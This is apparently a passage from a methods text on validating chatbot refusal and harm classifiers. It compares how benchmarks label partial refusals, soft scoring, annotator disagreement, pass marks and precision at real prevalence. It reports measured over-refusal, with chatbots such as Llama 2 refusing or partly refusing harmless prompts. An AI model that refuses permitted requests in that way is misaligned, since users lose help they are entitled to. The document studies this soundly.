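Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built XSTest from 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. They collected responses from five versions of three chatbots and sorted them into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. A response that only suggests alternatives is a full refusal. A partial refusal is any combination of refusal and compliance, including a response in which the chatbot first declines and then answers. Two annotators labelled each response. They agreed on 93.8% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the chatbot, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 to 0.97.

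WildGuardTest has no label for partial refusals, so its instructions classify each kind as a refusal or not. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the dataset and the WildGuard classifier, counts a response as a refusal if the chatbot helps with some parts of the request and declines others (a "selective refusal"). It does not count a "refusal then compliance" or an answer with warnings. Three annotators judged each of 1,725 prompt–response pairs, with a kappa of 0.72 for refusal. The team used the majority label and removed items on which no two annotators agreed, which could happen because "unsure" was also an option.

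Newer label sets use different criteria. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, examined whether chatbots protect some demographic groups from insults more than others. They call a response a partial refusal if the chatbot complies but adds a disclaimer, ethical considerations or elements of refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, consider only what the chatbot delivers, regardless of what it says it will do. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), about single words that trigger refusals, instead bases its label only on whether the chatbot says anywhere that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked.

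The next table applies each definition to three kinds of response.

| Label set | Does one task, declines another | Declines, then answers in full | Answers in full with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | partial refusal | partial refusal | full compliance |
| WildGuardTest | refusal | not a refusal | not a refusal |
| Khorramrouz and Levy | partial refusal | partial refusal | partial refusal |
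| Li and colleagues | partial compliance | full compliance | full compliance |
| *Which Words a Model Fears* | refusal | refusal | not a refusal |

The labels in the middle column run all the way from refusal to full compliance, although the response is the same.

Agreement on partial refusals can be poor even when overall agreement is high. Two annotators labelled 500 responses for Khorramrouz and Levy and reached a kappa of 0.84. They agreed on 97.2% of refusals and 78.6% of compliant responses, but only 48.6% of partial refusals. The overall kappa was still high because 86% of the responses were plain refusals. Two members of Li and colleagues' team reached a kappa of 1.0 on 100 responses, but they had first revised their definitions over three pilot rounds, so people outside the team would probably agree less.

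Yes-or-no definitions do not guarantee agreement either. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) defines a refusal as declining the central request, openly or implicitly. Three of the researchers applied this definition to 50 responses and reached a kappa of 0.70. Language models from three families each judged 250 responses twice using the label in *Which Words a Model Fears*, and all six verdicts matched on 98.0% of them. That label depends on one visible sentence, so it is evidently easy to apply, at least for language models, but it gives an operator little information about how much help the user received.

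### What a yes-or-no label does to the score

On XSTest's safe prompts, Llama 2 with its original system prompt (its standing instructions) fully refused 38% of the time and partly refused another 21.6%. Its refusal rate is 38% or 59.6%, depending on whether partial refusals count as refusals. On prompts with figures of speech, such as "killing time", the rate is 12% or 80%.

Those percentages correspond to 95 full refusals, 54 partial refusals and 101 compliant responses. Suppose one classifier flags both full and partial refusals, while another flags only full refusals. Which one looks better can depend on whether partial refusals count as refusals.

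| Treatment of the 54 partial refusals | Flags any refusal: sensitivity, specificity | Flags only full refusals: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Count as refusals | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.64, 1.00 |
| Count as compliance | 1.00, 0.65 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| r = 0.5 | 1.00, 0.79 | 0.78, 1.00 |

Each classifier is perfect under one yes-or-no rule and much worse under the other. Their scores are closer under the soft label, but its value of 0.5 is arbitrary because XSTest's categories do not record how much of the request the chatbot declined.

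Papers differ on whether a partial refusal counts as a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counts partial refusals as refusals. In its human check of 100 responses, one researcher labelled 58 refused, 8 partial and 34 complied, so this rule raised the number of refusals from 58 to 66. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, because the chatbot produced the harmful material.

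Reducing a graded classifier's output to refusal or compliance can also discard its middle classes. The LibrAI refusal classifier has six classes, from unwillingness to answer (0) to following the instruction without challenging any opinions in it (5). The WildGuard paper counts only class 5 as compliance. If a chatbot corrected a false assumption in a question and then answered it, the classifier might well choose a lower class, which would count as a refusal. Under WildGuardTest's own instructions, such a response is compliance. This mismatch may explain part of the classifier's low F1 of 70.1, compared with 66.3 for a simple keyword list.

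### Four sentences out of ten

Let the response about locks have ten sentences, four of which decline to explain lock-picking, so r = 0.4. The classifier gives it a refusal score of p = 0.7, which we can read for now as a prediction that seven of the ten sentences decline. The possible overlaps are:

- best case: min(0.4, 0.7) = 0.4
- expected: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28
- worst case: 0.4 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.1

Dividing by 0.4 gives sensitivities of 1.00 (best case), 0.70 (expected) and 0.25 (worst case) for this response. The corresponding specificities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0. The best-case specificity is only 0.50 because six sentences answer the user, while the classifier's score corresponds to only three that do.

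These ranges are wide because we know how many sentences each side marked but not which ones. Suppose we also have the marks:

| Sentences | 1 | 2–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | answers | answers | declines | declines |
| Classifier | answers | declines | declines | answers |

The overlap consists of sentences 7 and 8, so it is 0.2. Sensitivity is 2/4 = 0.50, and specificity is 1/6 = 0.17, since sentence 1 is the only answering sentence the classifier got right. Every sentence now has a crisp label from both the reference and the classifier, so an ordinary confusion matrix replaces the bounds.

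The expected value is a weak guess here because it assumes that the classifier's seven sentences are scattered at random, but the sentences of a refusal are usually next to each other. If the annotators had marked sentences 4 to 7, any run of seven consecutive sentences would have included all four, and the overlap would have been 0.4.

When evaluators pool sentences from many responses, longer responses count for more. Evaluators can weight responses equally by dividing each response's counts by its number of sentences before summing across responses, as the soft formula does implicitly.

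Getting comparable marks from the classifier is harder. Most refusal classifiers judge the whole response, and a score of 0.7 normally means 70% confidence that it is a refusal. A classifier that is certain the response contains a refusal would score it 1, and comparing that 1 with a share of 0.4 would penalise the classifier even though the two numbers measure different things. Running the classifier on one sentence at a time would produce marks, but a classifier trained on whole responses may perform badly on single sentences.

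Human labeling of parts of a response has a precedent in harm detection. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a test of a streaming guard, which checks a response while the chatbot is still writing it. Annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. The Qwen Team chose sentences because people agree poorly on individual tokens, but still had to discard responses with inconsistent marks. An evaluator of refusals would need annotators to label every sentence, not only the first that refuses.

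### When the share of sentences misleads

A chatbot might spend nine sentences explaining why it should not reveal the combination of a safe, then give the combination in the tenth. Counting sentences gives r = 0.9, but the user has everything they asked for, and both WildGuardTest and Li and colleagues would call this compliance. Conversely, r is only 0.1 if the chatbot gives nine sentences of background and then, in the tenth, declines the only thing the user wanted.

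Some refusals contain no declining sentence. If the chatbot answers a different, harmless question without saying so, the share of declining sentences is zero, but the response counts as a full refusal under XSTest. An empty response has no sentences to count. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, automatically classify empty responses as refusals, which is equivalent to setting r to 1 in soft scoring.

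Counting the user's tasks is often better than counting the chatbot's sentences. The lock request contains two tasks and the chatbot declined one, so r = 0.5 regardless of how long each part of the response is. This works well for prompts that list several tasks. WildGuard's training data include such prompts, with responses that decline only the harmful task. For a single request, annotators could list what a complete answer would contain and estimate how much of it is missing. This is closer to what the user cares about, but it takes longer and requires knowledge of the subject. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the chatbot revealed something dangerous should label that directly.

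### When annotators disagree about the mixture

Annotators may also disagree about how much of a response is a refusal. Suppose three of five annotators mark four of the ten sentences in the lock response as refusal, and the other two mark all ten because they think the user only wanted the instructions and the history was a diversion. The average r is then (3 × 0.4 + 2 × 1)/5 = 0.64. This average reflects both a mixture within the response and disagreement between annotators, but the soft formulas treat it only as a mixture.

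| Method, with p = 0.7 | Worst overlap | Expected overlap | Best overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the labels, then calculate the overlap | 0.34 | 0.448 | 0.64 |
| Calculate the overlap for each annotator, then average | 0.34 | 0.448 | 0.52 |

Averaging the labels first overstates the best-case sensitivity. For the two annotators who marked everything, the overlap must be 0.7, whichever sentences the classifier chose. For the other three, it can't exceed 0.4. The best overlaps therefore average 0.52, and dividing by 0.64 gives a sensitivity of 0.81, whereas averaging the labels first gives 1.00. With other labels, averaging first can also understate the worst-case sensitivity. Evaluators should therefore keep each annotator's marks separate and average only at the end.

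Categories hide this kind of disagreement. Two annotators who both choose "partial refusal" count as agreeing perfectly when kappa is calculated, even if one thinks the chatbot withheld a tenth of the answer and the other thinks it withheld nine tenths. The high kappas for XSTest's three labels therefore don't show that people would agree on a value of r.

### Refusal and harmfulness are separate classes

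Partial refusals show especially clearly that a response can be both a refusal and harmful. If a user asks for a racist joke and a stranger's home address, and the chatbot tells the joke but withholds the address, the response's refusal membership is 0.5 when counted by tasks, but its harm membership may be 1. A single scale from "refused" to "harmful" cannot represent this, because more of one would mean less of the other. Each class needs its own r, p, sensitivity and specificity, and the two memberships need not add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues also mention that their separate harm and refusal judges do not divide the prompts neatly between them.

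Some researchers nevertheless use safety labels in place of refusal labels. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) checked WildGuard's refusal labels against Llama Guard 3's safety labels, counting "safe" as refused and "unsafe" as complied. The two classifiers agreed on 93% of 200 responses. But all the prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and complying with a harmful request usually produces a harmful response.

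The shortcut fails when some of the prompts are harmless. The WildGuard team tested the same substitution in 2024. Llama Guard 2 reached a refusal F1 of 82.2 on the harmful prompts in WildGuardTest, but only 53.8 on the full set, which is lower than the keyword list's score.

Even a response to a jailbreak prompt can be safe without being a refusal. The Qwen Team trained one version of a small chatbot for safety alone and another for safety, helpfulness and few refusals. When the chatbot answered without written reasoning, WildGuard classified 100% of the first version's responses as safe and 96.6% as refusals. For the second version, the figures were 98.1% and 5.3%. An evaluator who counted every safe response as a refusal would have found almost the same refusal rate for both versions.

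### How well current classifiers detect refusals

In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compare their guard with other recent ones. The table shows F1 scores for refusal, averaged across benchmarks and weighted by benchmark size.

| Classifier | Refusal F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 91.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 90.7 |
| REALGUARD, 8 billion | 90.3 |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 89.9 |
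| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 89.6 |
| WildGuard | 89.4 |
| ThinkGuard, 8 billion | 77.3 |

The first six are within two points of each other. Qwen3Guard scores the same in strict and loose mode because its "controversial" class affects the harm label, not the separate refusal line.

The Qwen Team also reports precision and recall. On WildGuardTest, the 4-billion-parameter model had a recall of 98.4% and a precision of 83.3%, so about one flag in six was wrong according to the reference labels. With the dataset's 597 refusals and 1,180 compliant responses, this implies a specificity of about 0.90. On XSTest responses, recall was 98.9% and precision 90.7%, for a specificity of about 0.93.

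Those labels follow WildGuard's rules on both tests, so a chatbot that does one task and declines another counts as refusing completely, and one that declines and then answers counts as complying completely. For the "XSTest" refusal test, the WildGuard team collected new responses to XSTest's prompts, labelled them under its own instructions, and kept 178 refusals and 271 compliant responses after filtering for agreement between annotators. Qwen3Guard's own instructions only distinguish refusing or not complying from answering or complying, and have no rule for a response that does both. An F1 of 91 therefore measures agreement with one way of labelling partial refusals as either refusal or compliance. It does not show whether the classifier can tell how much of a request the chatbot declined.

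*Which Words a Model Fears* reports a sensitivity of 0.959 and a specificity of 0.942 for GuardReasoner, the best of seven methods, on 2,250 labelled XSTest responses. These are presumably the original responses from five chatbots to 450 prompts, which had three labels. On the safe prompts alone, the original responses include 172 full refusals and 123 partial ones, so how partial refusals are classified could noticeably change either score. The paper's two human annotators agreed on 97.9% of the responses, compared with an average of 96.4% across the five chatbots in the original three-label study. Merging two of the labels would raise agreement by removing any disagreement between them.

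Classifiers tend to label responses as refusals when people are unsure. In the human check for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, which oversampled difficult responses, two AI judges agreed on 89 responses and contradicted the human label on eight of them. In seven of those eight, the judges labelled the response a refusal and the human labelled it compliance. A panel of three models in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* matched all 39 unanimous human labels but differed from the majority on five of the other 11 responses, each time by labelling the response a refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that WildGuard matched the majority of three annotators on 89.5% of XSTest responses, and describes responses that WildGuard labelled refusals while the annotators were divided.

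A study that uses such a classifier to measure how often a chatbot wrongly refuses harmless requests will probably overstate the rate. To estimate the size of the error, the evaluator can read a random sample of the flagged responses and count those in which the chatbot gave the user a substantial part of what they asked for.

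## Comparing classifiers and setting a pass mark

Evaluators usually score classifiers to choose between them or to decide whether one is good enough to deploy. Partial labels can change a score greatly without affecting either decision. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimated how consistently annotators repeat their own labels to separate stable opinions from noise. They then compared each prediction with every annotator's stable opinion instead of one aggregated label. On a comment-toxicity task, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.95 to 0.73. But if the scores of all the competing classifiers fell by a similar amount, the same classifier would still score highest.

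### Do partial labels change the winner?

The German TikTok study by Hakimi and colleagues allows a direct check. They used 15% of their 1,200 jointly annotated comments to decide when to stop training and the other 1,020 for testing. They scored the classifiers' yes-or-no flags with the product formula, once with Beta-Binomial estimates of r and once with Dawid–Skene estimates.

The team trained classifiers on labels from people, from GPT-5.2 or from Qwen3.5, an open model. It built each version on four encoders, which are small pretrained language models. The main comparison was between classifiers trained on 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels and classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels. The GPT-5.2 version had the higher F1 on three encoders, and the human version had the higher F1 on the fourth, german-bert. This result was the same with majority labels and with both kinds of partial label, so the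 team concluded that it was not an artefact of majority voting.

That is correct for this pair but not for all the classifiers. The table shows the F1 scores on german-bert, averaged over the two classes and ten training runs.

| Training labels | Majority vote | Beta-Binomial | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | 0.740 | 0.613 | 0.735 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.620 | 0.742 |
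| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | 0.601 | 0.720 |
| 3,800 from Qwen3.5 | 0.708 | 0.616 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | 0.739 | 0.628 | 0.750 |

The classifier trained on human labels ranks first under majority voting, fourth under Beta-Binomial estimates and third under Dawid–Skene. The version with 24,774 Qwen3.5 labels overtakes it on german-bert and also on another encoder, gbert-base, although the paper describes the ranking as unchanged. Comparing the five classifiers with one another on each of four encoders gives 40 pairs. The Beta-Binomial estimates reverse the order of ten of them, and the Dawid–Skene estimates reverse seven.

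Most of these pairs had similar scores to begin with. Dawid–Skene reversed no gap larger than 0.012, and the Beta-Binomial estimates reversed gaps of up to 0.032. On the other three encoders, the same classifier came first with all three kinds of label. Partial labels therefore often reordered classifiers with similar scores but did not change the clear winners.

Whenever a reversal involved the classifier trained on human labels, that classifier lost. This may be partly because the Beta-Binomial r favours classifiers that flag a lot. With three annotators, a comment that none of them called hostile still gets an r of 1/5, so a false alarm on it counts as a fifth of a hit. The versions with 24,774 Qwen3.5 labels raised 148–170 false alarms on the test comments, compared with 118–150 for the versions trained on human labels.

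Hakimi and colleagues did not calculate best-case or worst-case values. Their flags were yes-or-no, so both would have equalled the expected values. The study therefore cannot show whether best-case and worst-case values would rank real classifiers differently when flags are soft.

### Letting raters give more than one answer

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of labels matters much more. They studied how evaluators choose a language model to rate the outputs of other AI systems, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. When they compared the models with human ratings that allowed only one answer, they sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their own method selected using response-set ratings.

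In a response-set rating, the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. For a yes-or-no question about harm, the possible ratings are "harmful", "harmless" and both. A rater who considers both answers reasonable but can give only one must choose between them, and people and models may choose differently.

Suppose people and two AI judges rate the same output. For the judges, the percentages refer to repeated runs.

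| | Only "harmful" | Both | Only "harmless" | Say "harmful" if forced to choose | Accept "harmful" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Judge 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Judge 2 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Judge 1 matches people exactly in which answers it accepts for this output. But when forced to choose, people who accept both answers label the output "harmless", while judge 1 labels it "harmful". Comparing forced choices therefore favours judge 2, which exactly matches the 20% of people who choose "harmful". An operator who wants to block any output that at least half of people could reasonably call harmful should block this one, but only judge 1 would block it.

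Better averaging can't solve this problem, because if 20% of people say "harmful" when forced to choose, the share who accept that answer could be anything from 20% to 100%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if every possible response set has its own answer option. For a yes-or-no question, a third option such as "depends on the context" would meet this condition, provided raters are told to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

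Response sets also change how the soft measures are calculated. In the example, 60% of people accept "harmful" and 80% accept "harmless", so the two memberships add up to 1.4. An evaluator can no longer calculate specificity from 1 − r and needs a separate membership for the harmless class.

### Why the two studies differ

Hakimi and colleagues changed how they combined the votes, but each vote was still a forced choice. One comment in their data, with an emoji that signals sarcasm, contrasts accepting people as they are with *Leitkultur*, the idea that immigrants should adopt a dominant national culture. The sarcasm could be aimed at either view. Classifiers trained on human, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labels all chose the same wrong reading with high confidence. With response sets, a rater could have marked both readings. Beta-Binomial and Dawid–Skene estimates cannot recover that answer from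 forced-choice votes.

The types of classifier also differ. Guerdan and colleagues compared general-purpose models, which resolved ambiguous cases very differently from one task to the next. The TikTok classifiers were all trained for one task, on labels that people or models produced by answering the same two questions, which probably limited how much the classifiers could differ.

The 31% is the largest loss, not the average, and it is based on partly hypothetical human response sets. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of the people who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this share over the range they had measured in the AI judges. The loss would be smaller if people rarely consider both answers reasonable.

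For a guard evaluation, the cheapest precaution is to collect both kinds of rating on a small random part of the test set. Guerdan and colleagues found that this was nearly as good as knowing exactly how raters turn response sets into forced choices. If only forced choices are available, they recommend comparing whole distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ h × log(h / j),

where h is the share of people who gave an answer, j is the judge's share, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The order matters, because the version with h and j exchanged selected worse judges. The measure suits only guards with graded scores. If a guard gives an answer zero probability and even one rater chose it, the divergence is infinite.

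### Contested outputs make classifiers look alike

In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain why a test set with many close votes is bad at separating strong classifiers from weak ones. They assume that a new expert agrees with the majority label as often as the original raters did. If the vote was 3–2, the expert's expected accuracy is 0.6, hardly better than the 0.5 of a coin toss. If the vote was unanimous, it is close to 1.

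The team tested this on 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Five radiologists supplied the reference labels. Three other radiologists and four AI models then judged the same X-rays. The three radiologists' average accuracy was 0.63 when the five had split 3–2 and 0.95 when the five had been unanimous, roughly as the coin-toss model predicts. The next table gives F1 scores for two of the nine findings.

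| Finding | Reference vote | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices (such as tubes and pacemakers) | 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| | 4–1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| | 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| | all | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| | 4–1 | 196 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | 5–0 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| | all | 500 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The model appears nearly as good as a radiologist at detecting an enlarged heart when judged by overall scores, but much worse when judged on the unanimous X-rays. The unanimous result is unreliable because only six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart. The result for support devices is much more reliable, with about 158 positive cases among the unanimous X-rays. Contested cases also made the older Gemini 2.5 look better than Gemini 3, but Gemini 3 was ahead on unanimous cases.

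Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. On HateXplain, accuracy was also much lower on contested posts than on unanimous ones. But a classifier could exceed their expected accuracy of 0.6, because the average expert casts one noisy vote, while a classifier could learn to predict the majority label and match it far more often than any single rater does. Results on unanimous outputs are better for comparing ability. Results on contested outputs show whether a classifier tends to block or allow borderline material, which an operator needs to know before choosing one.

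### Bounding the difference between two classifiers

It is better to compare two classifiers by calculating the difference in their sensitivity for each possible set of labels. Evaluators sometimes calculate a separate range for each classifier instead, and declare a draw if the ranges overlap. This wastes information, because both classifiers face the same outputs with the same true labels.

In the 100-output example, the first classifier flags groups A and B. Suppose a second classifier flags groups A, B and C. Over all possible labels for the 20 contested outputs in B and C, their scores are:

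| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Flags A and B | 0.67–1.00 | 0.86–1.00 |
| Flags A, B and C | 1.00 | 0.75–1.00 |

The second classifier's specificity can't be higher than the first's, because it flags everything the first one flags and so raises at least as many false alarms. Subtracting one specificity range from the other doesn't account for this. The ranges overlap, so the subtraction gives a difference of anywhere from 0.25 lower to 0.14 higher for the second classifier.

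Let x be the number of truly harmful outputs in group B and y the number in group C. There are then 20 + x + y harmful outputs and 80 − x − y harmless ones. The classifiers differ only on group C, where the second one catches y more harmful outputs and wrongly flags 10 − y more harmless ones:

gain in sensitivity = y / (20 + x + y)

loss of specificity = (10 − y) / (80 − x − y)

The gain is largest when all of group C and none of group B is harmful, which gives 10/30 = 0.33. The loss is largest when all of group B and none of group C is harmful, which gives 10/70 = 0.14. Neither can be less than zero.

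| Truly harmful among the contested outputs | Gain in sensitivity | Loss of specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Only group C | 0.33 | 0 |
| Groups B and C (strict policy) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 6 outputs in B and 4 in C, as the vote shares suggest | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Neither group (lenient policy) | 0 | 0.13 |
| Only group B | 0 | 0.14 |

The largest gain and the largest loss can't occur together. If group C is harmful, the second classifier has higher sensitivity without losing specificity, but if group C is harmless, it only adds false alarms. An evaluator who can get only ten expert rulings should use them on group C, because rulings on group B affect the size of the difference but not which classifier has the higher sensitivity or specificity.

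When each classifier flags some outputs that the other doesn't, the difference in sensitivity is

(harmful outputs flagged only by the second − harmful outputs flagged only by the first) / all harmful outputs.

When two classifiers' sensitivities are subtracted, the outputs on which they agree affect only the denominator. Experts can therefore establish which classifier is more sensitive on the test set by ruling on every output where the two verdicts differ, including those on which the annotators were unanimous. This avoids the bias of discrepant analysis because the outputs are chosen by the same rule for both classifiers, without using the reference labels. The size of the difference also depends on the total number of harmful outputs, so calculating it requires rulings on the other contested outputs, or at least an estimate of that total.

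These bounds apply to the 100 outputs in the test set. To allow for sampling error, the evaluator can resample the outputs, score both classifiers on each new sample, and record the difference.

### What a miss is worth

Suppose a missed harmful output costs k times as much as a false alarm. If a share q of a group's outputs is harmful, flagging one of them saves k × q on average and costs 1 − q. Flagging the group is worthwhile if

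q > 1 / (1 + k).

With k = 1, the second classifier is better only if more than half of group C is harmful. With k = 10, it is better if more than about 9% is harmful. The vote shares suggest that 40% of the group is harmful, so an operator with k = 10 should prefer the second classifier, even if the true share is only 10%. That operator would gain little by paying experts to decide exactly how many of the ten outputs violate the policy.

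The calculation is harder to apply when errors within a group vary in severity. Missing detailed instructions for a weapon is far worse than missing an insult, so an operator may need a different k for each category of harm. False alarms can also do harm that is lost in a single number, such as when a nurse can't get an answer about a lethal dose.

Reviewers can correct a classifier's errors only if they see them. Many operators would send outputs with low-confidence verdicts to a person, so reviewers would miss high-confidence errors. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, 2–14% of the errors made by classifiers trained on human labels had a confidence above 0.90. The range was 11–30% for the versions with 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 and 21–39% for those with as many from Qwen3.5. Two classifiers with the same F1 could therefore differ greatly in how many of their errors reach reviewers.

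### Which value must reach the pass mark

A pass mark for sensitivity alone is not enough, because a guard that flags everything would pass. The operator needs a minimum for specificity as well, and should set both before seeing any results.

When misses do more harm than false alarms, the pass mark should be applied to a cautious estimate of sensitivity. For the first classifier, this estimate is 0.67 if each contested output has one unknown label, 0.75 if one policy decision will settle all of them, and 0.70, the worst-case soft value, if outputs are only partly harmful and the classifier gives graded scores. The expected value of 0.87 is reasonable only if expert rulings on a random sample confirm that the vote shares match the share of harmful outputs.

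The best-case value should never decide a pass, because it resolves every doubt in the classifier's favour. For specificity, where errors are less harmful, an operator could accept the expected value of 0.94, or the lenient scenario's 0.88 if the policy is not yet settled.

A range allows three verdicts. The classifier passes if the whole range is above the mark and fails if the whole range is below it. Otherwise, the evaluator needs more rulings. Suppose the mark is a sensitivity of 0.80. The first classifier's range of 0.67–1.00 includes this value, so the result is open. It passes if (20 + x) / (20 + x + y) is at least 0.80, which simplifies to

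20 + x ≥ 4y.

If experts find no more than five harmful outputs in group C, the classifier passes whatever they decide about group B. If they find eight or more, it fails, because passing would require x to be at least 12 and group B has only ten outputs. They need to review group B too only if they find six or seven. Reviewing the contested outputs that the classifier left unflagged first does not bias the verdict, because any combination of labels in group B remains possible until someone rules on them.

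#### Why the ceiling belongs next to the mark

An operator used to ordinary sensitivity might set a pass mark of 0.90 for expected soft sensitivity on graded scores. In the example, a classifier that reproduced every vote share would score 0.84 and fail. Showing that ceiling next to the pass mark would reveal the mistake.

Setting the pass mark at a fixed fraction of the ceiling, such as 95%, only partly solves the problem, because exaggerated scores can exceed the ceiling. A guard that blocks or allows each output should instead have to meet the mark using the yes-or-no flags it will produce in use. The evaluator can check the graded scores separately with Sens_RMSE or the Brier score.

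#### Separate marks for agreed and contested outputs

Missing an output that all five annotators called harmful is hard to excuse, so the pass mark for these outputs should be strict. The test set must also contain enough of them. The classifier in the example caught all 20, but one that misses 14% of such outputs would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 2%, an evaluator needs roughly 150 such outputs and no misses.

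An equally strict pass mark would make no sense for contested outputs. Hakimi and colleagues asked an expert to label 120 of their comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the majority on 96.3% of the unanimous comments but only 71.8% of the split ones. Requiring a guard to match 95% of the majority labels on split comments would therefore hold it to a standard that this expert did not meet.

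An additional expert can provide a more realistic standard. The evaluator has the expert label the whole test set and scores those labels the same way as the guard's, as Elangovan and colleagues did with three extra radiologists. A guard that does about as well as the expert on contested outputs may be acceptable, provided that it also does well on the agreed ones. Without that condition, a weak guard could pass, because even random guessing scores close to an expert on 3–2 votes.

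### From the test set to real traffic

The first classifier flags 20 outputs in group A and 10 in group B. If 60% of group B is harmful, 26 of the 30 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 87%. But 30% of the test set is harmful, while in real traffic it may be 1%. The usual correction combines the sensitivity of 0.867 and the specificity of 0.943 with the new prevalence:

0.867 × 0.01 / (0.867 × 0.01 + 0.057 × 0.99) ≈ 0.13.

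Among 10,000 outputs, the classifier would catch 87 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag 566 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 13% of its flags would be correct. The negative predictive value would rise from 94% to 99.9%, mostly because harm is so rare. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that even an expert who matches the majority on 90% of cases would have a positive predictive value of just 8% at this prevalence.

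Uncertain labels matter more here than they did in the test set. If nothing in group B is harmful but all of group C is, sensitivity is 0.67, specificity is 0.86, and the predictive value at 1% prevalence falls to about 5%. If all of group B is harmful, specificity is 1.00 and every flag is correct. The predictive value could be anywhere from about 5% to 100%, depending on 20 contested labels.

Even the 100% would be unreliable, because a test set with 60 or 70 harmless outputs is too small to measure a low false-alarm rate. For at least half of the flags to be correct at 1% prevalence, the classifier in the example can wrongly flag at most 0.9% of harmless outputs. Showing this with 95% confidence requires about 340 harmless outputs if none are wrongly flagged, and more if any are.

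The correction also assumes that harmless outputs in real traffic are as difficult as those in the test set. In the example, all the false alarms come from group B. Suppose that real traffic contains the same proportions of groups A, B and C, and that harm is rarer only because there are many more clearly harmless outputs like those in group D:

| Group | Outputs in 10,000 | Equivalent harmful outputs | Flagged |
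|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| B | 33 | 20 | 33 |
| C | 33 | 13 | 0 |
| D | 9,867 | 0 | 0 |

The prevalence is again 1%, but 87 of the 100 flags are correct, as in the test set. Precision is 13% if borderline outputs make up the same share of harmless traffic as before, and 87% if all the additional traffic is easy. Most operators' precision will probably fall between the two.

In the TikTok data, about 21.7% of the test comments were hostile to immigrants, but Hakimi and colleagues had first filtered 277,902 comments down to 25,974 about immigration. GPT-5.2 labelled 5,651 of these as hostile, which is 2% of the original collection. On the test comments, the classifiers trained on 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels missed 55–79 hostile comments and raised 111–124 false alarms, so a little over half of their flags were correct. The standard correction to 2% prevalence lowers that share to 8–10%.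 That estimate is probably much too low, because comments about other subjects should be easy to recognise as harmless. The team had GPT-5.2 check 500 of the discarded comments, and it found none that referred to immigration.

An evaluator can avoid the assumption by having people label a random sample of the guard's flags from real traffic. This measures the positive predictive value directly. It gives no information about missed harm, so it can supplement the test set but not replace it.

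### A checklist for the validation report

A validation report should contain:

1. The guard's version, mode and threshold, and the method used to obtain any graded scores.
2. The rule for outputs on which the guard returned no verdict.
3. The full policy and the exact question put to the raters, including whether they could give more than one answer.
4. Who the raters were, how many judged each output, and whether the same people labelled the whole test set.
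5. How the evaluator selected the outputs, and an estimate of how common harmful outputs are in the traffic the guard will handle.
6. A separate confusion matrix for each level of agreement, with the number of outputs, the votes per output and the share labelled harmful.
7. The range over possible labels, and the scores under the strict and lenient readings of any open policy question.
8. For partial labels, what r represents and how the evaluator calculated it, with the ceiling next to each soft score.
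9. Confidence limits from a resampling method that matches how the evaluator collected the labels.
10. For a comparison of guards, the bounds on their differences on the same labels, and the number of outputs on which their verdicts differ.
11. Predictive values at the expected prevalence, with the assumption about borderline traffic, and the results of any check on real flags.
12. The pass marks for sensitivity and specificity, the value that had to reach each one, and the date on which the operator set them.
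13. Every rater's individual votes and the guard's verdict or score for each output, so that others can recalculate the results under a different policy.
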